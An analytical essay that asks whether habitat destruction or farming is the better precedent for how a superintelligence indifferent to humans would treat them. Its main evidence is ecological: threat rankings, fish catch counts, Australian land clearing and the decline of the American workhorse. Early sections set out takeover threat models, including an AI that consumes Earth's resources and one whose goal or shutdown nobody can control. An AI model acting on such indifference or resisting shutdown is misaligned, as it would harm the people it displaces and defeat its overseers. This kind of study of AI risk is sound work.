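# Habitat destruction, rather than farming, as the precedent for AI indifference to humans

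## The argument and its terms

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task. People trying to predict how one would treat humans have no earlier example to study, so they often reason from the closest precedent, how humans treat animals. They usually think of farming, understandably, since farmed animals are very numerous and farmers have nearly complete power over them.

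Farming is an unusual relation between a strong party and a weak one, because the farmer wants the animals. Most wild species have never received that much attention. When people drain a marsh to grow maize, they want the land and have no plans for the birds that nest there. Some writers on AI think habitat destruction is the closer parallel to how a machine with no use for people would treat them, and we can use the ecological record to check how far the parallel holds.

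### Wanting the animal and wanting the ground

Farming, hunting and fishing are forms of *direct exploitation*, in which people kill, catch or keep animals because they want the animals themselves. A farmer feeds the animals, breeds them and pays a vet because a dead herd yields nothing next year. The animals suffer as a by-product of producing eggs or pork cheaply. Their numbers follow demand, so far more chickens are alive today than would be if nobody ate them.

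*Habitat loss* is the conversion or degradation of the place a species needs for food, shelter and breeding. It is usually *incidental harm*, a side effect of an activity with some other aim. A maize grower who converts marsh to fields does not cage or feed the marsh birds, and may not know which species they are. Some of the birds move to other habitat, if it exists and is not already full. The rest fail to breed, and the population settles at the number the remaining marsh can support, which may be zero.

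One piece of land can involve both direct exploitation and habitat loss. A soya field that feeds pigs is part of how people exploit the pigs, and it is habitat loss for the animals that lived there before the soya. The argument contrasts two relations that an animal can have to people, and agriculture produces many cases of each.

Farming and habitat destruction suggest different futures for humans under a stronger power. Someone who reasons from farming will fear that the stronger party keeps people in large numbers and poor conditions for as long as they produce something it wants. Someone who reasons from habitat destruction will fear that it takes the land, energy and materials people live on and makes no effort to keep them at all. The remedies also differ. A cheap substitute for pork would end the confinement of pigs, and farmers would breed far fewer of them. It would help marsh birds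 only if it also made marshes less worth draining.

### The argument in four steps

1. Most of the harm that humans do to wild animals is incidental.
2. It happens because the animals have little use to humans and stand on something that humans can use.
3. Humans could come to stand in the same relation to a superintelligence, or to an *AI-empowered elite*: a small group that controls AI able to do the work and the fighting for which rulers once needed other people.
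4. So habitat loss is a better guide than farming to what would happen to those humans.

Premise 1, that most harm to wild animals is incidental, is a question for ecologists, who rank changes in land use as the greatest threat on land but fishing as the greatest threat at sea. The restriction to wild animals matters because someone who counted every animal that humans affect, and weighted the count by suffering, could well conclude that farming does more harm than habitat destruction. A defender of the argument can accept this, because farmed animals are useful and the argument concerns beings that are not.

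Premise 2 places the harm on animals that nobody needs and that live where somebody wants to build, dig or plant. The forecast changes if either condition fails. Cattle stand on valuable grass, but ranchers keep them there because they make the land profitable. Fish in the deepest ocean trenches have no buyers, but hardly anyone wants the trenches. The two conditions have not always occurred together. The American horse lost most of its economic use within decades, as engines replaced it. Mountain gorillas live on land that farmers could use, yet their numbers have recovered. A small fish held up the Tellico Dam in Tennessee, and a rare whale shares the Gulf of Mexico with the oil industry. Both cases test what a statute can do for an animal once its habitat becomes valuable.

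Ecological records cannot settle premise 3. For a superintelligence, the premise depends on what the system would still need from people and how much it would give up by leaving them their share of the planet. For an elite, the evidence is the political and economic history of what rulers have needed their subjects for and how they treated subjects they no longer needed.

The last step is an analogy, and it holds only to the extent that species are harmed because they are useless to humans and in the way. Some of the harm has other causes. People have wiped out some species without noticing them, and others that they would have saved if they could have agreed on who should pay. A superintelligence might have neither problem. The conclusion is also not a forecast of extinction. Road builders constantly destroy anthills, but ants remain among the most common animals on Earth because they need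 very little compared with humans and can find it almost anywhere.

### Where the comparison comes from

In 1751, David Hume imagined rational creatures too weak to resist us and argued that we would owe them "gentle usage" but not, properly speaking, justice.

In the literature on AI, the argument goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, who wrote in 2008 that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but that you are "made of atoms which it can use for something else". This already has the structure of premise 2, except that the valuable thing is the human body rather than the ground underneath it. A later version, about the ground, appears in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that the most likely outcome of a rush to build such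 systems is an AI that consumes the Earth for resources and wipes out humanity along the way.

The anthill comparison was in use by the mid-2010s. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, wrote that superintelligent beings might wipe out a city with no more hesitation than people feel about destroying an anthill while building a motorway. Eden was writing for policymakers and wanted to steer the discussion away from film robots. In Eden's account, the danger comes from *indifference*, which means giving no weight, for or against, to what happens to a being. Eden's other examples are pigs, which people keep in cramped cages because they like bacon, and the sea mink, which hunters drove to extinction. These differ from the anthill because people wanted the animals. Eden had no need to separate the examples, since none involves malice, but they lead to quite different expectations. Humans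 would be numerous if they were in the pig's position, but would be hunted one by one if they were in the mink's.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the comparison its best-known name, the "gorilla problem", in 2019. The ancestors of gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow", as he puts it in a passage quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024). Russell's point is that gorillas depend on humans, which would be true whether humans wanted the gorillas, their forest or neither. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* adds that people would become obstacles to a system that at least matched the smartest human in every domain and pursued a goal at odds with what almost everyone wants, if nobody could change its goal or shut it down. Their position would then be much closer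 to that of a marsh bird losing its habitat than to that of a farmed hen.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) cites versions of the thought by Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Richard Ngo as well as Russell, and then raises doubts about it. Carlsmith notes that human control over other species has limits, and that intelligence may not best explain the control humans do have, since a single uneducated human, alone, would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. He gives most weight to the point that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas humans can control many aspects of how they build AI and how much power they give it. This last point bears only on premise 3. It gives reason to hope that humans never end up in the marsh bird's position, but leaves open what happens if they do.

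Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a version of the road analogy without ants in interviews filmed for the documentary *iHuman* (2019) and later released as The Guardian's *Ilya* (2023). He said that humans are fond of animals but do not ask their permission before building a road between two cities. He expected the relation between humans and fully autonomous AI to be like that by default. He also thought it pretty likely that solar panels and data centres would cover the entire surface of the Earth, which would be habitat loss in the literal sense.

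Most people who build highways are not strictly indifferent to animals, and many would pay something to spare a deer, but they don't care enough to reroute the road. The precedent therefore covers an AI that cares about people a little as well as one that does not care at all.

A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *permanent disempowerment is the baseline*, compares the two precedents more directly than any of these and draws a partly hopeful conclusion. (*Disempowerment* is the loss of any effective say over the future, whether or not people survive.) It argues that factory-farmed animals suffer as a side effect of processes that extract value from them. The species that have lately moved towards extinction, even though many people want to preserve them, are those that take a lot of effort to preserve, because people have to find out what human activity is doing to them, get others to cooperate,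 and put up with any damage the animals cause. A mature superintelligence would have no instrumental use for humanity, and so no motive to build anything like a factory farm. Keeping humanity alive would also take little of its resources. The post therefore expects people to survive and live quite well on a small allotment, with no real share in the wider universe.

The argument depends on the AI caring about humans at least slightly, roughly as much as humans would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses that they could save with trivial effort. In the discussion underneath, the author put the chance of extinction at about 20%, and the chance that humanity gets a significant part of the universe's resources at perhaps 2%.

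Readers argued over the post using the same record. One pointed to indigenous peoples, and to extinct species that humans hadn't cared about enough, and asked why AIs trained on human data would do any better. Another answered that people do devote some effort to endangered species, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be enough to keep humans alive. Neither returned to farming as the model. They disagree over whether an AI would set aside those resources, and the small amount needed may not settle the question. As Yudkowsky remarks in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, a billionaire does not give $77 to whoever asks.

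### Four kinds of value

Whether a stronger party gives something up to spare an animal depends on what the animal is worth to it, and "worth" can mean several things. The sperm whale illustrates all of them.

*Use value* is what something is worth to people because they consume it, work it, visit it or watch it. Whalers killed sperm whales for their oil, and perfumers prized ambergris, a waxy substance from the whale's gut. Passengers on a whale-watching boat also get use value from whales, but only from live ones. Use value can therefore give people a reason to kill an animal or to protect it, and much of that value can disappear when someone finds a substitute, as the makers of lamp fuel did with petroleum.

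Something has *aesthetic value* when an observer finds it beautiful, interesting or symbolically meaningful. A reader of *Moby-Dick* may find the sperm whale magnificent without wanting anything from it. A small brown beetle has very little of this value compared with a large, striking animal.

*Existence value* is what people would pay for a thing to exist even if they never see or use it. Someone in Nebraska who sends $20 a year to a whale charity, but never intends to go near the sea, puts an existence value on whales. The American economist John Krutilla introduced the idea in a 1967 essay, "Conservation Reconsidered". Economists commonly estimate it by contingent valuation, which means surveying people about what they would pay. Assessors used such surveys to work out damages after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The result is a sum of money that one can compare with the profit from an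 oil field, and the profit may be larger.

*Intrinsic value* is worth that does not depend on anyone's use, enjoyment or preference. It is easy to confuse with existence value, because people who believe that whales matter in themselves are often the people who donate. If everyone stopped caring about sperm whales, their existence value would fall to zero, but any intrinsic value they have would not change. Intrinsic value protects whales only when people recognise it and choose not to kill them.

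The same distinctions apply when an AI is valuing humans. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, another page of their companion site, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would keep humans around only if they stayed useful or it cared about them in particular. They deny that humans can stay useful, which leaves only the kinds of value other than use value. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, is more hopeful about these, and suggests that a superintelligence without a body might covet the human capacity to fall in love or enjoy a meal. Van Belle discusses this as intrinsic value, but worth that depends on an AI finding human experience interesting is aesthetic value, or at best existence value, and would end if the AI lost interest. Van Belle concedes that such valuing can be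 narrow, since some people value sharks mainly for their fins and rhinoceroses for their horn, and have no need of the rest of the animal.

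## What harms wild animals most

Testing premise 1, that most of the harm humans do to wild animals is incidental, requires first deciding what to count. Conservation biologists mostly count species and study what threatens each with extinction, while people who study animal welfare count individuals and study how many die, and how. The two methods can give very different results. Fishers kill far more vertebrates than farmers do, but mostly small, abundant fish, whereas a bird species close to extinction may have fifty members left and nobody hunting it.

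### What pushes species towards extinction

*The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss* (Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues, 2022) is the most systematic attempt to rank the causes. It compares five: changes in the use of land and sea, direct exploitation, climate change, pollution, and invasive alien species. Counting the papers on each would have measured which topics ecologists like to study, so the team used only studies that had compared at least two of the five. Their searches found 45,162 candidates. They screened the titles and abstracts of 3,822, read 575 in full and kept 163, most of which covered only the years since 1970.

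They then compared the causes in pairs within each study. If a study ranked land use above hunting and hunting above climate change, land use earned a point against each of the other two, and hunting earned a point against climate change. Tied causes earned half a point each. A global study counted fifteen times as much as a local one, and the team gave extra weight to measures of biodiversity that few studies had used. Each cause ended up with a score between 0 and 4, where 4 would mean that it ranked above the other four causes in every study.

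Changes in land and sea use came first with 2.83, and direct exploitation second with 2.46. Jaureguiberry and colleagues resampled their studies 10,000 times to see how far the order depended on which studies were included, and the difference between the top two was far from significant (P = 0.92). The overall ranking therefore supports premise 1 less than it first appears to. On land, changes in use had a solid lead, at 3.16 against 2.34. In the oceans, exploitation came first and climate change second, which makes sense, since people can't plough the open sea and mostly want fish from it. Exploitation also came first in Africa and the Americas, though the differences between regions could be due to chance. Nearly 30% of the head-to-head comparisons went against the overall order.

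On these figures, premise 1 looks right on land, wrong at sea and unproven for the planet as a whole. However, "direct exploitation" in this literature is too broad a category for the argument, because it includes logging as well as fishing, hunting and the wildlife trade. Loggers exploit trees, but the birds that nested in them lose their habitat, as birds do when a marsh is drained.

### Where to put logging

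The best-known result on the other side depends heavily on this. In 2016 Sean Maxwell and colleagues published a comment in *Nature*, "The ravages of guns, nets and bulldozers", on 8,688 species from the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) database of species' extinction risk and its causes. Overexploitation affected 72% of them, or 6,241 species, and agriculture 62%. The shares overlap because most species face several threats. The University of Queensland's press notice, *Guns, nets and bulldozers driving species loss* (2016), attributed the loss to both overharvesting and the conversion of habitat to farmland. Going by the percentages alone, though, people harm more species by overexploiting them than by farming their habitat.

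Logging accounts for much of that 72%. It affected a little over 4,000 species by Maxwell's count, far more than hunting or fishing did, and many of these were forest animals that loggers were not seeking, such as the Bornean wren-babbler, a small ground bird. If we remove every species for which logging is a listed threat, about 2,200 overexploited species remain, a quarter of the total. This removes too many, because people also hunt some of the animals in logged forests, and some of the species are trees cut for their wood. The comment also divided habitat loss into several categories, with separate ones for towns, transport and energy production, but put nearly every way of taking a wild plant or animal into one.

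Hogue and Breon (2022), in *The greatest threats to species*, sorted the same database by a rule much closer to the distinction in premise 1. They counted a species as overexploited only if people harvest that species. Logging therefore counts as overexploitation for a mahogany tree but as habitat destruction for a bird that lives in it. Habitat destruction affected 88.3% of 20,784 threatened species, and overexploitation affected 26.6%.

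A list of threats can mix serious ones with trivial ones, so Hogue and Breon also drew a random sample of 2,155 species and read the assessors' written reasons for classing each as threatened. For each species, they gave one point to the threat they judged most harmful, or split it between two threats if both were clearly dominant. Habitat destruction was the main threat for 71.3% of species and overexploitation for 7.4%. Overexploitation's fall from 26.6% to 7.4% suggests that even when people hunt or collect a threatened species, something else usually does more damage.

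These are the best figures for premise 1, but they have some weaknesses. The Red List includes plants, which are not part of the argument, and it covers the land far better than the sea. One flaw in the coding, however, understates unintended harm. Hogue and Breon moved unintended damage from logging into habitat destruction but left unintended damage from fishing under overexploitation, so an albatross that drowns on a hook meant for tuna counts as exploited.

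More recent work has tended to build on the ranking. Eyres, Ball and colleagues (2025), in *LIFE*, mapped how many extinctions to expect if people turn more of the remaining natural land into fields, using 30,875 species of land vertebrates. In their model, a species' chance of lasting another century depends on how much of its original habitat is left:

chance of persisting = (habitat now ÷ original habitat)^0.25

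They illustrate the method with an exponent of 0.25 and also test others. At 0.25, a species whose habitat shrinks from 100% to 90% of its original area loses less than 3 percentage points of its chance of persisting. A species that drops from 20% to 10% loses about 11 points, so clearing the same area does roughly four times the harm. The damage a farmer does by clearing one more field therefore depends largely on how much habitat earlier farmers cleared, which the farmer may have no way of knowing.

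The model is not independent evidence for premise 1. Eyres and colleagues chose to model habitat partly because they already regarded its loss as the greatest threat on land, and partly because global maps of hunting and invasive species are poor. But they also cite Red List figures, for land vertebrates only, in which agriculture threatens 70% of species and logging 46%. They expect land-use change to remain the largest single threat for at least the next few decades.

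### Whether the ranking matters

In *Ranking threats to biodiversity and why it doesn't matter*, Bellard, Marino and Courchamp (2022) think that ranking threats misleads people. The order changes with the place, the kind of animal, the period and the measure. Invasive species are a leading cause of recorded extinctions, especially on islands. Habitat loss is the main problem for amphibians, while birds and mammals, on their reading, suffer most from overexploitation. Hunters probably killed off most of the giant mammals of the Pleistocene, long before farming began. Some 80% of species face more than one threat, and threats can make each other worse, so ranking them separately understates their combined effect. Bellard and colleagues also cite Maxwell's comment for the claim that habitat loss comes first and overexploitation second, but the comment's headline percentages show the reverse.

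Bellard and colleagues worry that a government that reads "habitat loss is the greatest threat" may neglect the rats on an island where rats are eating all the eggs. That is a good reason not to divide a conservation budget according to a global ranking, but it is a weaker objection to premise 1, which only needs to distinguish direct harm, to animals that people wanted, from incidental harm, to animals that they didn't. Pollution and climate change are incidental, like habitat destruction, and so are most invasions, such as that of the rats, which people shipped by accident. Grouping Hogue and Breon's dominant threats in this way attributes about 85% of threatened species to incidental causes and 7% to direct ones, with mixed or unclassified causes making up the rest. Ranking the incidental causes differently would not change their total.

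The larger total includes harms that premise 2 doesn't explain, though. Premise 2 says that animals suffer incidental harm because they occupy something people can use. That fits a bird in a marsh that somebody wants to drain, but not a polar bear losing its sea ice, since the bear is in nobody's way and the people burning the oil may live on another continent. Perhaps an eighth of the species in Hogue and Breon's sample are threatened mainly by pollution, invasive species or climate change, so they support premise 1 but not premise 2.

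Body size also complicates the analogy. Bellard and colleagues note that exploitation threatens large vertebrates more, while habitat loss and pollution threaten small ones more. This fits the idea that people hunt the animals that are most useful to them, since a large animal carries more meat. But it means that the pattern of incidental harm is clearest among frogs and small birds, which few people would choose to compare with humans.

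A species that people hunt or collect may well decline faster than one that is losing its forest. In *Ongoing over-exploitation and delayed responses to environmental change*, Cornford, Spooner and colleagues (2023) modelled the trends of 1,751 monitored populations of birds and mammals. Hunting or collecting was associated with a decline of more than 7% a year in birds, enough to halve a population within a decade. The effect on mammals was smaller but still large. Land conversion had more mixed effects, with some small mammals increasing, and these effects took about three years to appear in birds and nine in mammals. Researchers may be more inclined to monitor populations that are already under pressure from hunters, so the size of the hunting effect is uncertain. Still, habitat loss seems to lead the species rankings mainly because it affects nearly every species.

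A farmer owns the cattle and loses money when they die, so the farmer has a reason to keep the herd numerous. These hunted populations have no owner, and a hunter who spares a wild duck may only be leaving it for the next hunter. Direct exploitation can therefore wipe out animals when nobody has a stake in next year's supply.

### Counting individuals

Fishing harms the most wild animals if we count individual animals instead of species. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) publishes the world's catch in tonnes, so Mood and Brooke (2024), in *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually*, converted tonnes into numbers of fish. They collected 691 typical fish weights from research papers, seafood sellers and government sites, used these to estimate weights for 480 species or groups, and divided each one's tonnage by its weight. For the remaining 38% of the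 tonnage, they used the weights of related species, or an overall average for unidentified fish. They estimated that the average annual catch of 77 million tonnes from 2000 to 2019 contained between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion fish.

The range is wide because the weight of a fish varies a lot within a species. The choice of weights doesn't change the figure much. Six of seven alternative calculations gave similar results, and the seventh gave 1.0 to 2.6 trillion. Both authors work for animal-welfare organisations, but the method is simple division, and anybody who distrusts the weights can substitute others. If anything, the total is low, since it leaves out illegal catches, fish that crews throw back dead, and fish that die in lost nets. The average fish in the total weighs between 36 and 73 grams. More than a quarter of the fish are anchoveta, a small anchovy that boats from Peru and Chile catch.

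People kill far more wild fish than farmed vertebrates. Mood and Brooke calculate that wild fish made up 87.5% of the vertebrates people killed for food or feed in 2019. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) estimates that people killed about 124 billion farmed fish that year, compared with 80 billion farmed birds and mammals. People wanted the wild fish, at least as raw material, so measured by the number of animals killed, direct exploitation accounts for a vast amount of the harm to wild animals.

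People also use a larger share of species than the word "exploitation" may suggest. Darimont, Cooke and colleagues (2023), in *Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences*, examined IUCN records for 46,755 vertebrate species and found that humans use 14,663 of them, or 31%, including nearly half of all bird species. (Their summary rounds the 31% up to "more than a third".) Of the land species that people take, 74% are used in the trade in pets and captive animals and only 39% are eaten, with some used for both.

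This doesn't refute premise 1, because use is often harmless to the species. Darimont and colleagues found that use was a recorded threat to 12% of all the vertebrate species they examined, and that only 4% both faced that threat and were at risk of extinction. People have no recorded use for about two thirds of vertebrate species, so any harm they do to those species will almost always be a side effect.

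### What happens on a cleared hectare

Nobody records the animals killed by habitat loss the way fisheries record their landed catch. The fullest attempt to count them comes from Australia, especially Queensland, where landholders cleared about 296,000 hectares of woody vegetation in 2014–15, 91% of it to make pasture.

A common way to clear land in Australia is to drag a heavy chain between two bulldozers. Animals that shelter instead of running, such as lizards under bark or possums asleep in a hollow, may die under the machines or the falling timber. Finn and Stephens describe other injuries in *The invisible harm*, a 2017 review of the veterinary evidence. An animal that falls with its tree can suffer a deceleration injury, in which the body stops but the organs and brain keep moving. A kangaroo or wallaby that flees in panic can develop exertional myopathy, a breakdown of overworked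 muscle that can kill it some time after it stops running.

Animals that survive the clearing are left on bare ground, exposed to predators and with little shade, food or water. Some dehydrate or starve. Stress and hunger weaken the immune system, so wounds and parasites that a healthy animal could cope with become dangerous. Some animals are hit by vehicles, tangled in fences or drowned as they try to leave. Those that reach uncleared bush usually find other animals already living there, and may fail to breed for want of a nest hollow or a mate. Relocated animals face the same shortage of space. WWF-Australia (2017), in a report on clearing and animal welfare, called for compulsory wildlife rescue before bulldozing begins, but added that the receiving habitat must have room for the animals.

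Finn and Stephens also read the laws that govern clearing in five Australian states. The laws tell officials to consider loss of biodiversity, salinity, water quality and greenhouse gases. None of them expressly tells an official to consider the suffering of the animals that live on the site. Someone looking for an example of indifference in the strict sense could hardly find a better one than a permit form with no box for the animals' suffering. (Whether destroying habitat legally harms a protected animal is a separate dispute in the United States.)

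The death tolls are calculated by multiplying estimates of how many animals live on a hectare of each kind of vegetation by the area cleared, and assuming that practically all of them die. Harold Cogger and colleagues used this method for mammals, birds and reptiles in *Impacts of Land Clearing on Australian Wildlife in Queensland* (2003), written for WWF-Australia, and estimated about 100 million deaths a year at the clearing rates of the late 1990s. Finn and Stephens applied it to Queensland and New South Wales with more recent rates and estimated more than 50 million a year. WWF-Australia's *Tree-clearing kills 68 million animals in Queensland in two years* (2017) takes its figure from an update by Cogger, Dickman and Ford, *Australian animals lost to bulldozers in Queensland 2013-15* (2017).

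Vegan Australia's *Millions of native animals killed to clear land for animal farming* (2017), an advocacy group's summary of the WWF work, breaks the yearly toll into 900,000 mammals, 2.6 million birds and 30.6 million reptiles. Because reptiles make up nine in ten of the deaths, an error in the number of small skinks per hectare would change the total far more than an error in the mammal or bird figures. The assumption that nearly all the animals die is more reasonable than it sounds, because if the surrounding bush is full, a lizard that settles there has probably displaced another. In effect, the method estimates how many animals the land supported before clearing, and for species that need trees, the number it can support afterwards does fall to nearly zero.

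Koala deaths from land clearing in Queensland show how much a species' losses can depend on the law. Few animals are more popular than koalas, and they were no less popular when the deaths rose. WWF-Australia (2017) estimated that at least 503 koalas died because of clearing in 2010–11 and at least 1,796 in 2015–16. At least 5,184 died over the four years after the state relaxed its controls, and WWF estimated that 2,818 of them would have lived under the earlier law.

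A crude comparison suggests that most of the wild vertebrates people kill by clearing land or fishing are fish they set out to catch. Clearing in Queensland kills about 34 million mammals, birds and reptiles a year on 296,000 hectares, or roughly 115 per hectare. The FAO puts deforestation worldwide at around 10 million hectares a year, which at Queensland's density would kill a little over a billion of these animals annually. Tropical forest may hold many more, but even at ten times the density the total would be about 12 billion, or 1% of the low estimate for wild fish. These numbers are rough, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of a hundred to change the answer.

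This comparison deserves limited weight for two reasons. First, it leaves out invertebrates. A hectare of woodland holds far more insects than lizards, and ploughing and spraying kill insects on land that farmers cleared long ago. No one has a count of these deaths to compare with the fish deaths, and including them could easily reverse the order again, at least for people who think insects matter. Second, a death toll misses most of what habitat loss does. Clearing a forest kills the animals living there and prevents those that would have been born there every year afterwards, whereas a sensibly fished anchovy stock replaces its losses. But it isn't obvious that preventing a generation of lizards harms any particular lizard, which is one reason welfare researchers and conservationists end up with different counts.

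### The cattle and the ground under them

Farming, including growing soya to feed pigs, is the main cause of habitat destruction. Eyres and colleagues attribute more biodiversity loss to food and farming than to any other sector. Most farmland is used to feed animals. Joseph Poore and Thomas Nemecek estimated in *Science* in 2018 that meat, dairy, eggs and farmed fish take up about 83% of the world's farmland, including both pasture and fields that grow feed, but supply only 18% of the world's calories.

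The 2019 edition of the Wilderness Society's *Drivers of Deforestation and Land Clearing* (2025) found that beef production was the leading cause of land clearing in Queensland. Beef production harms both cattle and wild animals. Graziers want the cattle and keep them alive until they are worth selling, but clearing land for pasture destroys the habitat of skinks that live under bark.

Mood and Brooke estimate that 56% of the fish caught in 2010, by number, were made into fishmeal and oil, much of which feeds farmed fish, pigs and poultry. So the trillion or so wild fish that seemed to count against the habitat precedent are also, to a large extent, an input to farming.

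A cheap substitute for beef would very probably spare some of Queensland's bush, because pasture accounts for nine-tenths of the clearing. The overlap between farming and habitat destruction suggests that the harm to unwanted animals depends greatly on how much land the wanted thing takes up. People who got the same number of calories from beans would need much less land, without caring any more about wild animals. In Ilya Sutskever's forecast of an Earth covered in solar panels and data centres, the panels would take up land as cattle do now.

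### The Rocky Mountain locust

People had good reason to exterminate the locust of the American West, but they seem to have done so by accident. In the 1870s its swarms stripped farms across the Great Plains. Observers put one 1875 swarm at about 110 miles wide and 1,800 miles long, and estimates of its size run to trillions of insects. Several states paid bounties for dead locusts or their eggs, farmers trapped locusts by dragging tar-covered pans across their fields, and Congress funded a commission to study the problem. These efforts had little effect on the species, but the swarms later stopped, and collectors took the last known living specimens in 1902.

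In 1990 the entomologists Jeffrey Lockwood and Larry DeBrey proposed an explanation for the locust's extinction. Between outbreaks, they argued, it survived only in a limited set of river valleys in the northern Rockies, where females laid their eggs in the top layer of soil. Settlers moved into the same valleys in the 1880s because they had the flattest and best-watered ground in the mountains. They ploughed it, irrigated it, planted hay and let cattle trample the streamsides. Ploughing buries eggs too deep to hatch or brings them up to dry out, and flooding can drown them. A few thousand farmers working a small area could have destroyed the breeding population during a lull, when there were no swarms to replenish it.

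Ploughing remains the best explanation available, but the evidence is circumstantial. Nobody was studying the valleys at the time, so Lockwood and DeBrey inferred the cause from old records, which show that the locust's refuges and the spread of farming overlapped in place and date. Other writers have blamed the loss of the bison or a change in climate. Some have suggested that the locust was only a swarming form of a grasshopper that is still common, though later work on preserved specimens counts against that.

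If this explanation is right, the locust shows that an enormous population can be much less secure than it looks. Unlike the ants that survive road building, the locust had to retreat every few years to one kind of place, which people also wanted to farm. The settlers' hatred of locusts added surprisingly little to the harm, because they would have ploughed the same valley fields if they had never heard of locusts.

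### The premise that remains

Premise 1 is too broad. The evidence supports a narrower claim that on land, most of the wild species humans have brought close to extinction are there chiefly because people took or altered their habitat, rather than because people wanted the animals. This claim doesn't hold in the oceans, where exploitation is the leading cause, or for the deaths of individual vertebrates, most of which happen in fishing nets. The narrower claim is still the relevant one for whether a kind of being survives alongside a stronger one, and habitat loss is the right place to look. Someone who cares more about how many individuals suffer has good reason to start with fishing and farming.

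## The American horse after it lost its economic use

Under premise 3, humans would lose their usefulness to a stronger party. American workhorses went through that change, losing nearly all their usefulness to people in about forty years. Marsh birds can't illustrate it because they were never very useful to people.

*The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) reports that the number of horses and mules fell from 26.5 million in 1915 to 3.1 million in 1960, the highest and lowest figures in a series that starts in 1900. The true low was probably somewhat higher, because the government surveys behind the series missed many horses kept for pleasure.

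### Why farmers gave up their horses

Tractors did the same work faster and for less money. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, cites a 1943 study in the South in which a tractor cut the per-acre cost of some jobs by up to half compared with mules. In 1940 there was one tractor for every four American farms, and by 1956 about one for each. About two-thirds of the farms that still used horses or mules in 1956 worked them on fewer than ten days that year.

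Work animals lasted longest in the South, where labour was cheap and many cotton and tobacco farms were too small to pay for a tractor. People commonly expected mules to remain part of southern farming for a long time, but the number of mules plummeted after the Second World War (Ellenberg 2007, *Mule South to Tractor South*).

A horse needs feed even when it has no work. At the peak, roughly a quarter of American cropland grew feed for horses and mules, so a farmer who sold a team also freed the fields that had fed it. The workhorse therefore met both conditions in premise 2, because it had little use and took up land that had other uses.

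In the first half of the 1920s, the average value of a farm horse dropped from $97 to $63, even though horses were getting scarcer. Farmers responded by breeding fewer, and about half as many foals were born in 1924 as in 1918. By then, 43% of farm horses were at least ten years old and only 11% were under four.

### Unborn foals and slaughtered horses

A stock of horses and mules shrinks when farmers breed too few to replace those that die, so a fall of 23 million does not mean that people killed 23 million. Nearly every horse alive in 1915 would have died by 1945 whatever farmers did. If horses lived 15 years on average, a stock of 26 million would need about 1.7 million foals a year to hold steady. If farmers bred half that number, the stock would at first shrink by almost 900,000 a year without anyone killing a horse early. The actual fall in the 1920s averaged about 630,000 a year, so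 reduced breeding could account for all of it.

Slaughter mattered more towards the end. Csorba reports that federally inspected plants killed 18,700 horses and mules in 1940 for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats. That was about one in 800 of those on farms. In 1952, the peak year, the plants killed more than 357,000, or over one in twenty. The farm count fell by more than 12% that year, and it's hard to see how old age and a lack of foals could have caused that alone.

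From 1940 to 1958, inspected plants killed about 3.4 million animals, while the number on farms fell by 11.4 million. Csorba estimates that 40 to 50% of "disappearing" horses became animal food in most of the later years. "Disappeared" means the net fall in the count from one year to the next. Every foal that replaced a dead horse reduced that net fall, so slaughter made up a smaller share of all deaths than the percentages suggest. But the figures omit uninspected plants, the canneries that bought cheap range horses before 1940, and rendering works, which boiled carcasses down for fat. It seems likely that most of the decline came from farmers choosing to breed fewer foals, and that a few million horses also died sooner than they otherwise would have.

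Mules depended on breeders even more than horses did, because they are almost always sterile and someone has to mate a donkey with a mare to produce each one. Klinkenborg (2017) reports in *6 Million Mules* that the United States had no mules on record in 1786, nearly 6 million at the peak in 1925, and 28,000 in 2007.

### Riding as a new use

Horse numbers recovered because people found another use for horses. By the 1960s more Americans could afford to ride for pleasure, and the population has grown considerably since then, though nobody is sure by how much. The American Horse Council, a lobbying group, counted 9.2 million horses in 2003. The 2002 farm census found only 3.75 million horses, ponies, mules and donkeys, but it left out anyone who sold less than $1,000 of farm produce a year. The vets' association estimated from a household survey that there were 5.1 million horses in 2001.

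Kilby prefers the Council's figure because updated farm and household counts add up to 9.1 million, though the two counts probably overlap, which would make that sum too high. A broader government survey found 5.3 million animals at the start of 1999. The recovery therefore reached between a fifth and a third of the 1915 peak. When APHIS, the Department of Agriculture's animal-health service, surveyed owners in 2015, most of the places it covered had fewer than ten animals and were homes or farms whose owners kept them for personal use.

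Nate Soares writes in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the remaining horses are around because some people care about them and enjoy having them. This seems right, but a horse that someone rides at weekends is still useful. The horse's recovery shows that an animal that has lost its use can do well if people find a new one for it, which is more encouraging than the forecast in premise 3. The free-roaming horses of the West are a better test of what happens to horses that have no use, since most of the people who want them there will never ride one.

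### The 1971 Act

These horses, often called mustangs, descend from domestic horses that escaped or that their owners released, beginning with Spanish horses in the sixteenth century. Kilby notes that until the 1960s people could take them more or less freely, to tame them, sell them for pet food or stop them competing with livestock for grass. Velma Johnston, a Nevada secretary, campaigned against this for years, and many schoolchildren wrote to Congress. In 1971 Congress passed the Wild Free-Roaming Horses and Burros Act, which also covers wild donkeys.

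The Act requires the government to protect the animals as "living symbols of the historic and pioneer spirit of the West", a phrase quoted in KLCC's *Judge limits wild horse capture in southeastern Oregon* (2026). Of the four kinds of value, this is aesthetic value, because it rests on what horses mean to Americans. Many supporters also see existence value in the herds.

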